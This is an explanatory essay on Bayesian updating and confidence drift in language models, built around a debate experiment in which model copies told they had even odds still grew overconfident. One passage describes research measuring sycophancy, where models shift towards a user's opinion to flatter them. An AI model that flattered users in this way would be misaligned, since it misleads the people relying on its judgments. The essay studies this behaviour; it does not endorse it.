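# Whether language models update correctly when told a base rate or their chance of winning

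## What correct updating from stated odds requires

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next word is. People also use these models to judge other probabilities, such as whether a patient has a disease, whether a job will finish on time, or which side has the better argument. The prompt, the text a user gives the model, often contains a relevant number. Some prompts state a base rate, which is how often something happens in the relevant group before anyone knows anything about the particular case. Others state the model's own chance of success. Both kinds of number are stated odds. The model may later receive evidence that bears on the same question, and researchers can test whether it then revises the number by the right amount, but only if they have a standard for what that amount is.

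In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), two copies of the same model debated a policy motion, and each was told that it had exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning because its opponent was identical. Each copy gave three speeches and, after each one, privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average final rating was 57.1. A single debater's final rating need not be 50 to be correct, because the debater has by then read two of its opponent's speeches, which may be good evidence that it is ahead or behind.

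### Bayes' rule and the average of many updates

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 50 per cent is 1 to 1, 60 per cent is 3 to 2 and 75 per cent is 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability assigned to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability assigned after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) test models with the ratio form of Bayes' theorem because it lets them compare two possibilities without listing all the others.

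Suppose a debater can look for a sign of how the debate is going, such as the opponent leaving one of the debater's arguments unanswered, and that 60 per cent of future winners and 40 per cent of future losers see this sign. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so a debater that starts at even odds and sees the sign should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a 60 per cent chance of winning. The sign's absence is also evidence. It occurs for 40 per cent of winners and 60 per cent of losers, a ratio of two thirds, so a debater that starts at even odds and looks for the sign without finding it should drop to 40 per cent.

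No one can tell from a single debate whether a rise in a debater's estimate from 50% to 60% is a mistake, but the average across many debates can reveal one. Half of all debaters win. If a sign of winning appears for 60% of winners and 40% of losers, it appears in 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 of cases. The half who see the sign should raise their estimates to 60%, and the other half should lower theirs to 40%, so the average stays at 50%.

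The balance does not depend on the numbers chosen. Write H for "this side wins" and E for the sign. The probability of H given E, multiplied by the probability of E, is the probability that both are true, and the same holds when the sign is absent. Hence:

P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

The left-hand side is the average posterior and the right-hand side is the prior, so a rational agent's expected future probability equals its present one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale; another example is a player's fortune in a fair game. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation of this rule with witch trials, in which inquisitors treated an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, but also treated her staying as proof because they believed the devil had detained her. A debater that gains confidence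 whether its opponent argues badly or well violates the same rule.

Under correct updating, rises and falls in confidence need not be equally common. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two rival hypotheses about a series of trials. The first is that success has a probability of exactly one half, and the second is that every success rate is equally likely at the outset. The two hypotheses start out equally probable. After five successes in a row, the second has a probability of 84 per cent. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 80 per cent, would raise that to 90 per cent, while a failure would lower it to 60 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the 6-point rise and the 24-point fall cancel. The number of debaters who grew more confident therefore shows little about whether they updated correctly. The relevant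 measure is the average change in confidence, with falls counted as negative.

This lets researchers judge a record of changes in belief without knowing the correct probability, as Augenblick and Rabin (2019) point out for human forecasters in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. A record in which every change is from one half to three quarters is, in their words, "a clear violation of the martingale property". They acknowledge that their own statistic would miss this violation. It compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, so it is good at detecting a pull back towards 50 per cent but cannot detect errors in moves that start at exactly 50 per cent.

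Another measure has a similar gap. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line that predicts the change in a model's estimate from its starting estimate. An upward slope means that higher starting estimates tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, a pattern they call entrenchment. If every estimate rose by seven points, the slope would be zero and the measure would miss the rise. For models told to start at 50, the average change is the better test. Here, "confidence drift" means an average movement in one direction that the evidence does not justify.

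The property concerns what the agent should expect, and real data will match that expectation only if the starting probability was right. If a rational observer is told that a coin is probably fair when it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, their estimate of the chance of heads will tend to rise as they watch it being flipped. Selecting cases by their outcome also biases the test. In the example above, future winners end on average at 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 and future losers at 48, so a study of winners alone would find a rise even if every update was correct. A debate between identical copies avoids both problems if results are averaged over both sides, since exactly one of the two must win.

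Passing the test is also weaker evidence of correct updating than failing it is of incorrect updating, because a model that repeats "50" after every speech satisfies the martingale property while ignoring everything it read. There is some dispute about whether the property is the right standard. The post *polarization is not standard bayesian* argues that people's beliefs often evolve predictably as they sort into ideological camps, and that theories of rationality must account for this. The dispute matters less when the true odds are known, because drifting away from them also makes the estimates wrong on average.

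### Prior, report and stipulation

A probability in a prompt can play any of three roles, and the correct response differs with the role.

A stated probability may be a prior, a starting point that should change with evidence. If 1 per cent of people have a disease and a positive test is ten times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't, a positive result changes the odds of having it from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. People often give such base rates too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. How much a prior should change also depends on the evidence behind it. A rate estimated from ten thousand cases should change more slowly with new observations than a guess should.

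The number may instead come from a source that can be wrong, so the model has to treat it as evidence and weigh how reliable the source is. Suppose a model would put its own chances at 70 per cent and a coach tells it 50. If the model thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the coach knows the true figure, and would otherwise stay at 70, it should answer 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54. This distrust should show in the model's first answer, before any speeches.

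Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to users' opinions in *BASIL*. A rational agent treats an opinion as evidence, so a model that shifts towards its user's view is not necessarily flattering them. To separate rational updating from flattery, they record the model's probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, then with the same opinion from the user. They treat a larger shift for the user than for the third party as a sign of sycophancy.

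Finally, the number may be part of the definition of the problem. If a puzzle says that a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the sixth toss is still 50 per cent after five heads, and a solver who starts to doubt that the coin is fair is solving a different puzzle.

Prasad and Nguyen's prompt, "By definition, you have exactly a 50% chance of winning this debate", is worded as a stipulation but can be read in two ways. If it applies to the final answer, 50% is the only correct answer, whatever happened in the speeches. If it describes the chance of winning before anyone has spoken, it is a prior, and a debater whose opponent has dropped an argument may reasonably go up to 60%. Under both readings, the debaters' answers should average 50%. A model that treated the sentence as a doubtful report could coherently have a different average, but it would need a reason to doubt the sentence, and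 the prompt gives a strong reason to believe it by stating that the model is debating a copy of itself.

### Calibration and coherence

Calibration and coherence are two standards for judging probabilities, and they are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should win about 70 per cent of the debates in which it puts its chances at 70 per cent. Checking calibration normally requires many outcomes. A set of probabilities is coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world.

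Atwell and colleagues measure coherence by asking a model separately for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not, and for its posterior. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from the first three answers and compare it with the one the model gave. In the debate example, a model that gives 50, 60 and 40 per cent for the first three should give a posterior of 60 per cent. If it answers 75, it is incoherent, even if 75 is closer to the truth. Conversely, a model that starts with a prior of 90 per cent in an even contest and updates correctly from there is coherent but badly calibrated.

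The martingale property requires coherence over time, but in a contest between copies of a model, violating it also affects calibration. If debaters put their average chance of winning at 57% and exactly half of them win, they are overconfident by 7 points as a group, and researchers can tell this without knowing who won any debate. This helped Prasad and Nguyen, who had tried a panel of AI judges on debates between different models and found its verdicts too unreliable to use for their main findings.

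### Ways of reading a model's belief

Both standards assume that a model has a probability that can be measured. Atwell and colleagues define a model's beliefs as the estimates it gives when asked. They treat these estimates as behavioural commitments and make no claim about the model's internal workings. This is a sensible minimum, but researchers measure a model's probabilities in several ways, and these do not always give the same result.

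The most direct measure is the stated estimate, the number a model gives when asked. Researchers can ask for a percentage, ask the same question repeatedly and average the replies, or, as Atwell et al. also do, ask how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true. Instead of asking for an estimate, He et al. have a second model read the first one's reasoning and score the confidence it expresses from 0 to 1.

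A continuation probability is the probability the model assigns to an outcome as the next word of a text. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with two fair dice. One can ask the model for the chance that the dice sum to seven, or give it a sentence about the throw that stops just before the total and measure the probability it assigns to "7". The correct probability is one in six either way.

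Their medical example shows how much the two can differ. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards, along with the share who work in such wards. In a multiple-choice question about how likely a given worker was to have anxiety, the model assigned 99.96 per cent probability to the correct option, which was 11 per cent. When continuing a conversation about the same worker, it favoured anxiety as the diagnosis, although the same figures make burnout more likely, at roughly 15 per cent.

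Part of the explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Asking a model for a probability prompts it to calculate one. Its prediction of the next word in a text depends on the odds but also on what writers usually put there, and Mondal and colleagues found that unrelated events earlier in the text could shift it too. Imran and colleagues, who build their coherence measure from continuation probabilities, say it is unclear whether these capture the beliefs a model would act on. The evidence on which method is more trustworthy is also mixed. Atwell and colleagues cite evidence that probabilities given in words are better calibrated, while Prasad and Nguyen cite work in which continuation probabilities are fairly well calibrated after initial training on text but less so after further training on human preferences.

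The choice of reading also determines what a test of the martingale property measures. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applies the property to the model's predictive probabilities as a sequence of data grows, whereas *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a sequence of the model's own answers. A model might pass one test and fail the other.

A bettor's stake matches their probability of winning only if the payoffs make that the best stake. At even money, a gambler who cares only about average winnings should stake everything if the chance of winning is 51 per cent and nothing if it is 49. Prasad and Nguyen asked models for a figure that represented their chance of winning, and prompted them to think of it as a sum in dollars to encourage moderation. The figure is closer to a stated estimate than to a real wager, but a model could still treat it as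 a stake. The models also wrote private reasoning with each bet. In debates where they knew their odds were even and their reasoning included a numerical estimate, the bet was out of line with that estimate in 15.9 per cent of cases.

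## Debates in which models were told they had a 50 per cent chance of winning

Prasad and Nguyen posted their debate experiment as a preprint in May 2025 and revised it the following month. Most earlier work on models' confidence had used factual questions, which a model answers once. A debate has several turns, so a model that starts out overconfident can correct its estimate as the opponent's case emerges. A debate also has only one winner, so two debaters who each claim an 80 per cent chance of winning cannot both be right, whereas two models can both be justifiably confident about an easy factual question.

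### The design

The experiment used ten models available in early 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and two from DeepSeek (a general chat model and a small model trained on the output of the larger R1). They debated six policy motions, with each side giving an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech.

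Each debater first rated its confidence in winning after writing its opening speech but before reading anything from its opponent. The difference between its first and last ratings therefore shows how its confidence changed once the opponent began to argue back.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four main conditions, which gave 120 debaters per condition:

- Different models debated each other, with private ratings.
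- Each model debated a copy of itself, with private ratings and no stated chance of winning.
- Each model debated a copy of itself, and the prompt added the sentence defining its chance of winning as exactly 50 per cent. This is the informed self-debate.
- Each model debated a copy of itself, and the ratings were public, so that the opponent could see them.

They also tried three other changes to the prompt, none of which stated a chance of winning. One asked the debaters to consider how the opponent could win, one asked for perspective-taking, and one described the opponent as highly skilled. The table gives the average ratings after the opening and closing speeches.

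| Condition | After opening speech | After closing speech | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | +10.4 |
| Copies, no stated odds | 64.1 | 75.2 | +11.1 |
| Copies, told 50 per cent | 50.0 | 57.1 | +7.1 |
| Copies, public ratings | 63.5 | 74.2 | +10.7 |
| Asked to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | +3.1 |
| Asked for perspective-taking | 71.0 | 76.7 | +5.7 |
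| Told the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | +6.7 |

The correct average is 50 in every cell.

### What the stated number changed

Debaters who were not told they had a 50 per cent chance of winning gave estimates that were too high at the start and rose further during the debate. When copies of the same model debated each other, their closing estimates averaged 75.2 per cent, so the two sides' estimates typically added up to about 150 per cent. When different models debated, the total was about 167 per cent. Each model facing a different one might have believed it was the stronger of the two, although both could not be right. That belief may account for some of the gap between the average opening estimates, which were 72.9 per cent for different models and 64.1 per cent for copies of the same model.

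Telling the debaters they had a 50 per cent chance of winning brought their average opening rating down to 50.0, though individual ratings may have been higher or lower. Each debater had already written a speech for its own side by then, so arguing for a position did not by itself push the average above 50. The entire rise in the average came between the opening and closing speeches.

Telling models they had a 50 per cent chance of winning removed the entire 14-point excess from their opening ratings, but it only reduced the rise over the course of the debate from 11.1 points to 7.1, a cut of a little over a third. A model that took into account that the contest was even would be expected to do better on both measures. The averages better fit a model that took 50 per cent as its starting point and then responded to the speeches much as it otherwise would have, though they cannot rule out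 a mixture of the two across models.

Telling the models that they had a 50 per cent chance of winning did eliminate the most extreme cases. Without that information, both copies closed with ratings above 75 in 21 of the 60 self-debates (35.0 per cent), and both sides did so in 61.7 per cent of debates between different models. No informed self-debate ended that way. Most ended with both copies between 51 and 75, a milder contradiction in which each copy rated itself the likelier winner of a contest that both had just been told was even. The average of 57.1 therefore did not come from a few very overconfident debaters.

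### Differences between the models

Two of the ten models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, ended the informed self-debates with an average confidence of about 50 per cent, close to the chance of winning they had been given. The other eight ended between 53.9 and 65.8 per cent. Since the overall average was 57.1 per cent, those eight must have averaged about 59. The overall average therefore understates their typical closing confidence by about 2 points and overstates that of o3-mini and QwQ-32B by about 7.

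Both exceptions are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The experiment gives only weak evidence that this training fixes the problem. The DeepSeek model trained on R1's output also reasons at length, but it was among the eight whose closing confidence was above the stated 50 per cent. Each model also supplied only about a dozen debaters per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

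The two models that stayed near 50 may have weighed the speeches correctly or just repeated the figure in the prompt. Checking whether their individual ratings rose in debates they went on to win and fell in debates they lost could distinguish these explanations, but it would require a reliable judge of who won.

Neither model was immune to overconfidence in general. Across all ten models combined, opening ratings were 14 points too high in self-debates without the stated odds, and stating the odds lowered them. The result for o3-mini and QwQ-32B shows an ability to keep to odds that someone else has supplied, which is narrower than the ability to judge one's own chances unaided.

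### Public ratings

Public ratings opened at 63.5 and closed at 74.2, about a point lower than the private ratings at both stages. This suggests that display was not an important cause of the high ratings, since a debater trying to intimidate its opponent or impress a judge would have reason to inflate only its public rating.

Publishing the ratings should also have made the debaters more cautious. If a debater puts its own chances at 64 and its opponent also claims more than 50, at least one of them is overconfident. The averages show no sign that the debaters took this into account. Their confidence rose by 10.7 points, almost as much as when they could not see each other's ratings.

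It is unclear whether the prompt in this condition told the models they had a 50 per cent chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen say in their text and tables that it did not, but the prompt printed in their appendix includes the sentence. If the models received that prompt, the sentence that held the average opening rating at 50.0 in private had almost no effect in public, which would be a strange result and more important than anything the paper claims. A copying error in the appendix is more likely, because the public ratings closely match those of copies that never saw the number. The paper also gives 72.92 as the average opening rating across all four conditions, but that is the figure for the condition with different models, and the average of the four is 62.62. Neither problem affects the informed self-debate, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the prompts against the code.

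### Prompts that gave no number

A user might try the three remaining changes to the prompt without knowing the true odds. When debaters were asked to consider how the opponent could win, their confidence rose by 3.1 points, the smallest rise of any condition and less than half that in the informed self-debate. The request did little to lower their overall confidence, which was 67.0 at the opening and 70.1 at the close. The closing figure is still 20 points too high and 13 points above the closing average of debaters who knew the odds.

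Telling models they had a 50 per cent chance of winning corrected their starting confidence, but much of the later rise remained. Asking them to think about how the opponent could win limited the rise, though they still started far too confident. None of the seven conditions in the table used both instructions in the same prompt. An obvious next step would be to combine them and see whether confidence starts at 50 per cent and stays there.

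Perspective-taking helped less. Ratings rose from 71.0 to 76.7, ending slightly higher than those of copies with no special instructions. Describing the opponent as highly skilled barely changed the average opening rating, which was 63.9 with the warning and 64.1 without it, although ratings later rose less with the warning. A debater with no other information about its opponent should lower its rating after such a warning, because it has reason to expect a harder contest. The models may have based their opening ratings on the quality of the speech they had just written rather than on a comparison with the opponent. That would explain why describing the opponent had so little effect while telling the models their chance of winning had so much, but the averages alone do not establish it.

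### Human debaters

Human debaters are overconfident too. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) compared American college debaters' predictions of their success with their results. Prasad and Nguyen report that the debaters' average prediction was 65 per cent. This is almost the same as the average opening prediction of models facing copies of themselves without stated odds, and about eight points lower than that of models facing different models.

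The human predictions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. For numbers between 0 and 100 that average 65, the largest possible standard deviation is about 48, which would require every debater to predict either certain victory or certain defeat. Many of the students must therefore have made predictions close to 0 or 100. With predictions this spread out, an average of 65 is compatible with a good number of debaters expecting to lose.

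Meer and Van Wesep were testing a theory that some overconfidence is worth having because confidence improves performance. If the theory is right, experience should make predictions more accurate in other respects without removing the bias, and this is what they found. For example, suppose a novice predicts a 65 per cent chance of winning before every round and wins half of them. A veteran also wins half, but she predicts 90 per cent before the rounds she wins and 40 per cent before those she loses. Her average is also 65 per cent, so she is just as overconfident, but her predictions distinguish the rounds she wins from those she loses. Similarly, the models' average doesn't show whether the debaters with higher ratings argued better.

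The students' predictions do not show how confidence changes during a debate. The closest human evidence on that comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then asked for the probability that the proposing side would win most of the other debates held on the same motion at the same time. The question excluded the debater's own debate, so it measured confidence in the case rather than in the debater's own skill. Since both sides were predicting the same event and had been assigned at random, their answers should have agreed on average.

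After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already thought their own side of the motion was stronger than their opponents thought it was. On two of the study's three measures of belief, the gap between the sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than in typical laboratory studies of the same effect. The hour of debate that followed did not close the gap or widen it by much, even though debaters listened to the other side and could list more of its arguments afterwards than before. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation, because debaters spend their effort finding arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for how one-sided the search was.

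People were biased before the first speech, and their bias stayed roughly constant. In the informed self-debates, the models' average confidence showed no bias after the first speech, but a bias appeared during the exchange. This difference may be partly because one study asked about a side's case and the other about a debater's own chance of victory. Still, the comparison shows that hearing the opposing case is not enough to correct people's confidence, and that people as well as language models can fail to become less confident when opposed.

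The human debaters also had money at stake. The survey paid out a prize with a probability that depended on the accuracy of the answer. If a debater reports a probability q, and R is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the chance of receiving the prize is:

1 − (R − q)²

A debater who believes the true probability is p maximises the expected chance of the prize by reporting q = p, and any other report lowers that chance by (q − p)². The penalty for a small exaggeration is therefore tiny. Reporting 57 per cent when one believes 50 lowers the chance by about half a percentage point, which is worth roughly 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros. Raising the prize from 5 euros to 50 had no statistically significant effect on the debaters' bias. The models had nothing at stake in their ratings, but this result suggests that modest real stakes might not have changed much even for a debater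 that cared about them.

### Later debates between models

No one appears to have published a replication of the informed self-debate with models from late 2025 or 2026. The finding that confidence rises from 50 to 57 comes from one preprint, which tested models that their developers have since replaced. Many newer models reason at length before answering, as o3-mini and QwQ-32B did, so the rise may be smaller today. It may just as well persist, as it did in the DeepSeek reasoning model.

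Researchers have continued to study debates in which models state their confidence, but with the aim of getting correct answers more often. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They report their confidence in an answer rather than in winning. Two models that both give the right answer can both be 95 per cent sure of it without contradiction, so high ratings on both sides are not a sign of error.

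Confidence of this kind can be informative. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate either Meta's Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4 and attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each answer. On a broad test of academic knowledge, when either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-4 corrected the other's wrong initial answer, the model that was right had started out more confident on average. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4's initial score averaged 81.0 and GPT-4o-mini's 71.6. When GPT-4o-mini corrected Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.5 and Phi-4 68.0. These averages leave out any debates in which a confident model talked its partner out of a correct answer.

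*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that when identical models exchange answers and give each the same weight, the expected chance that a model answers correctly does not change from round to round. For example, suppose a model's leanings amount to three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly three times in five. It then reads an answer from a copy with the same leanings and adds one vote for that answer. Three times in five the copy's answer is right, and the model's share of correct votes rises to 4/6. Otherwise the share falls to 3/6. The average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before.

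This chance comes from the answers a model gives, whereas the debaters who were told their odds were even had to estimate their own chance of winning. A debate between copies of a model can therefore leave their accuracy unchanged while each copy becomes more confident that it will beat the other. Zhu and colleagues treat the lack of change in average accuracy as a defect, because their debates are meant to improve answers. They train models to state their confidence more accurately and to give more weight to answers from confident partners. On six sets of reasoning questions, this did better than both ordinary debate and a simple majority vote. They did not ask any model for its chance of winning.

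## Whether the rise from 50 to 57 per cent is an error

The case for calling the rise an error depends on one fact about a debate, which is that exactly one side wins. Suppose two copies of a model debate many times, and each gives a closing rating. If the ratings of side A are calibrated, their average equals the share of debates that A wins, and the same goes for side B. Those two shares must add up to 1:

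average rating of A + average rating of B = P(A wins) + P(B wins) = 1

The two sides' chances of winning add up to 100, so calibrated ratings average 50. Final ratings in the informed self-debates averaged 57.1, so the two sides' ratings added up to about 114, which is 14 points too high whichever side wins.

The correct average is 50 per cent whatever the speeches contain, because a strong rebuttal raises one side's chance of winning and lowers the other's by the same amount. This is true for any judge who has to name one winner. If a judge could declare a draw, the correct average would be below 50 per cent and the excess would be larger.

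### Side advantage and unequal information

One objection is that 50 per cent may have been the wrong figure for any given debater. The AI jury awarded the opposition 43 of the 60 debates between different models (71.7 per cent). Sixty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about once in a thousand tries, so either the format or the judges favoured the opposition.

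The judges' verdicts may be unreliable. The jury had six members, two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model, and two of those three models were also debaters. All six agreed in only 23 debates, and they split three against three in seven. The side with the higher total of the judges' confidence scores won, which is a questionable method because the study was testing whether models' confidence can be trusted. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain the tilt towards the opposition.

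Even if the opposition's advantage was real and carried over to the self-debates, the correct ratings would still average 50, because every self-debate supplied one rating from each side. The correct averages would be about 72 for the opposition and 28 for the proposition. A debater that noticed the advantage would have good reason to move away from the number in its prompt, and its opponent would have equally good reason to move the other way.

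Another objection is that the debaters had different information. At the close, each knew all three of its own speeches but only two of its opponent's. Two rational debaters in that position can give ratings that don't add up to 100.

For example, suppose each closing speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other. A side with the only strong closing wins 70 per cent of the time, and two equally good closings leave the chances even. A debater that has just written a strong closing does not know which kind its opponent wrote, so it should put its chances at 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. One that has written a weak closing should say 40. The pairs then work out as follows:

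| Closing speeches | Share of debates | Sum of the two correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 25% | 120 |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 100 |
| Both weak | 25% | 80 |

In a quarter of debates in this example, both sides correctly rate themselves the likelier winner. So a single debate in which both copies end above 50 does not prove that either made a mistake, even though at most one of them will win. The objection does not hold for the average, because the two ratings of calibrated debaters must add up to 100 on average, however their information differs. Debates with a total of 120 must be balanced by others with a total below 100, as they are in this example. In the actual experiment, the low totals were too few or too close to 100 to balance the high ones.

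The example also overstates how much a debater should raise its rating, because it treats the two closings as independent. The same model wrote both, and each copy had been told so. A copy that thinks it has written a strong closing therefore has some reason to expect a strong one from its opponent, and should raise its rating by less than it would against a different model.

### Two models that started low

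Opening ratings averaged 50.0 but varied considerably between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened the informed self-debates at about 36 and Qwen-Max at about 43. Both ratings then rose sharply. The changes in the ten models' averages add up to 70.8 points, and these two models account for 36.0 of them.

| Models | Opening | Closing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max | 40 | 58 | +18 |
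| The other eight | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| All ten | 50 | 57 | +7 |

Some of the rise was therefore a correction. The average for both sides of a self-debate should also be 50 at the opening, so Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max began about 14 and 7 points too low. Together they gained 36 points, of which 21 brought them up to 50 and 15 took them past it. If both had opened at 50 and closed where they did, the average for all ten models would have risen 5 points instead of 7, from about 52 to 57.

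This weakens the finding that the models opened at 50, but not the finding that they closed too high. Being told the number did not make the typical model open at exactly 50. Eight models opened slightly too high on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max opened much too low, and the errors happened to cancel. "A rise from 50 to 57" is therefore a fair description of the average but not of most of the models. The closing excess does not depend on the opening estimates, since the average close without those two models was also about 57.

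### Bets and probabilities

Another possible excuse is that the ratings were bets. The payoff rules described in Prasad and Nguyen's appendix would not have rewarded honest probabilities, and simple wagers in general don't. Suppose a debater with a probability *p* of winning stakes *b* dollars out of 100, gains *b* if it wins and loses *b* if it loses. Its expected gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

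The best stake is therefore all or nothing unless *p* is exactly one half. If a winner gains *b* but a loser loses nothing, the expected gain becomes *p × b*, and the debater should bet 100 however poor its chances. Unlike the squared penalty in Schwardmann and colleagues' survey, neither rule rewards honesty.

The rise from 50 to 57 per cent is hard to call an error under the first rule, because when *p* = ½ every stake has an expected gain of zero. A debater that fully accepted its even odds could write down 57, or even 95, without losing anything on average.

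That would excuse the ratings only if the debaters treated them as stakes under such a rule, and there is little evidence that they did. Prasad and Nguyen print the instructions for all three speeches, which cover at length what the judge will reward and penalise but include no payoff for a bet. A debater maximising its winnings would also jump to 0 or 100 as soon as the speeches moved its estimate off 50, yet most informed self-debates ended with both copies between 51 and 75. When a debater's private reasoning included a numerical estimate, its rating usually agreed with it.

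### The small number of debates

Each model gave only 12 closing ratings per condition. In the self-debates, these came from about six debates, so the ratings were not independent. If one model's ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its average would be at least about 3 points, and a closing average of 53.9 could not be distinguished from 50.

The average across models is more reliable. Counting each model's closing average as one observation gives ten observations, two at about 50 and eight between 53.9 and 65.8, with an overall average of 57.1. The standard error of that overall average is at most about 2.1 points, wherever the eight fall within their range. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore no wider than about 52 to 62, which excludes 50.

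A cruder check gives a similar answer. Eight models ended clearly away from 50 per cent, and all eight were above it. If models were as likely to end too low as too high, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

Both calculations treat the ten models as independent, but they are not fully independent. They came from five developers who use similar methods and much of the same training text, and all ten debated the same six motions. The results can establish that these models from early 2025 were overconfident at the end of the debates, but they are weak evidence for a figure that would apply to models in general.

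### The prompt for public ratings

For the public ratings, Prasad and Nguyen's main text says that debaters could only infer their even odds from the fact that they faced a copy of themselves, but the prompt in Appendix H states the number outright. This conflict affects what the ratings show about how well stating a number works.

If the debaters received the prompt in the appendix, the obvious explanation for their high opening ratings would be bluffing, since the only difference from the informed self-debates would be that the opponent could see the rating. The experiment would then have measured two separate problems, a drift in private estimates and a much larger exaggeration in public ones.

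Bluffing, though, would have to add 13.5 points to the private opening average of 50.0 and 17.1 points to the private closing average of 57.1. Both results would then have to fall, by coincidence, within about a point of the ratings from debaters who had no audience and had never been given the number. A copying error is much more likely. Checking the code that assembled the prompts would settle the question, as would running new public debates with the sentence in half of them.

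### What might cause the rise

The speech instructions are an obvious possible cause of the rise. Prasad and Nguyen gave debaters a template for each speech. The opening template had sections for two or three arguments and an explanation of how they fitted together, but none on the opponent. The rebuttal template had sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", although it also had one for the debater's own vulnerabilities. The closing template had no section on vulnerabilities. In that speech, the debater had to identify gaps in its opponent's replies, show how the points it had won proved its case, and explain why any losses did not undermine that case.

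Under Bayes' rule, a passage headed "Why We Win" should not affect the rating that follows it. Every debater had to write one, whether it was going to win or lose, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a model treated its own passage as evidence anyway, its confidence would rise in the later rounds, where the templates require such passages, but not in the opening. Average confidence in the informed self-debates followed that pattern.

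The same pattern could come from the role of advocate, since a debater assigned a side may search for arguments one-sidedly even without a template, as Schwardmann and colleagues suggested human debaters do. Roles can also change a model's stated confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions of varying difficulty and told them to answer as different personas, such as an expert or a layman. The models' confidence shifted in line with stereotypes about the personas. Being told to play an expert is not evidence that one's answer is right, so a model whose confidence changes with that instruction might also change its confidence when told to play the winning side's advocate.

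An advocate's role cannot fully explain overconfidence that grows during a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots tended to become more overconfident even when they had done badly. They were being tested on their own performance and had no opponent. Cash, one of the researchers, said that models "often fail to learn from their own behavior". Finishing a piece of work may be enough to make a model rate it more highly. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot in that research could be wrong without anyone else being right, but it suggests that advocacy may add to an existing tendency.

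Training on human preferences is a third possible explanation. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may rate confident answers highly. This could explain why debaters who were not told their odds opened so far above 50. It is less clear why such training would lead debaters who were told their odds to open at 50 on average and then raise their ratings during the debate. The experiment cannot test this explanation directly because it did not compare the same model before and after such training.

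Models may also tend to answer with a number around 70 when asked how confident they are. Without stated odds, average opening ratings were similar across conditions, ranging from 63.5 to 72.9, and hardly changed when the opponent was described as highly skilled. Xu and colleagues found something comparable in question answering, where models' confidence responded less to task difficulty than people's does. On this account, stating the odds in the prompt suppresses the tendency at first, but the effect weakens as the debate goes on. If a closing rating is a mixture of the stated 50 and the 75.2 that copies reached without stated odds, an average of 57.1 implies a weight of about 72 per cent on the stated number and 28 per cent on the habitual one.

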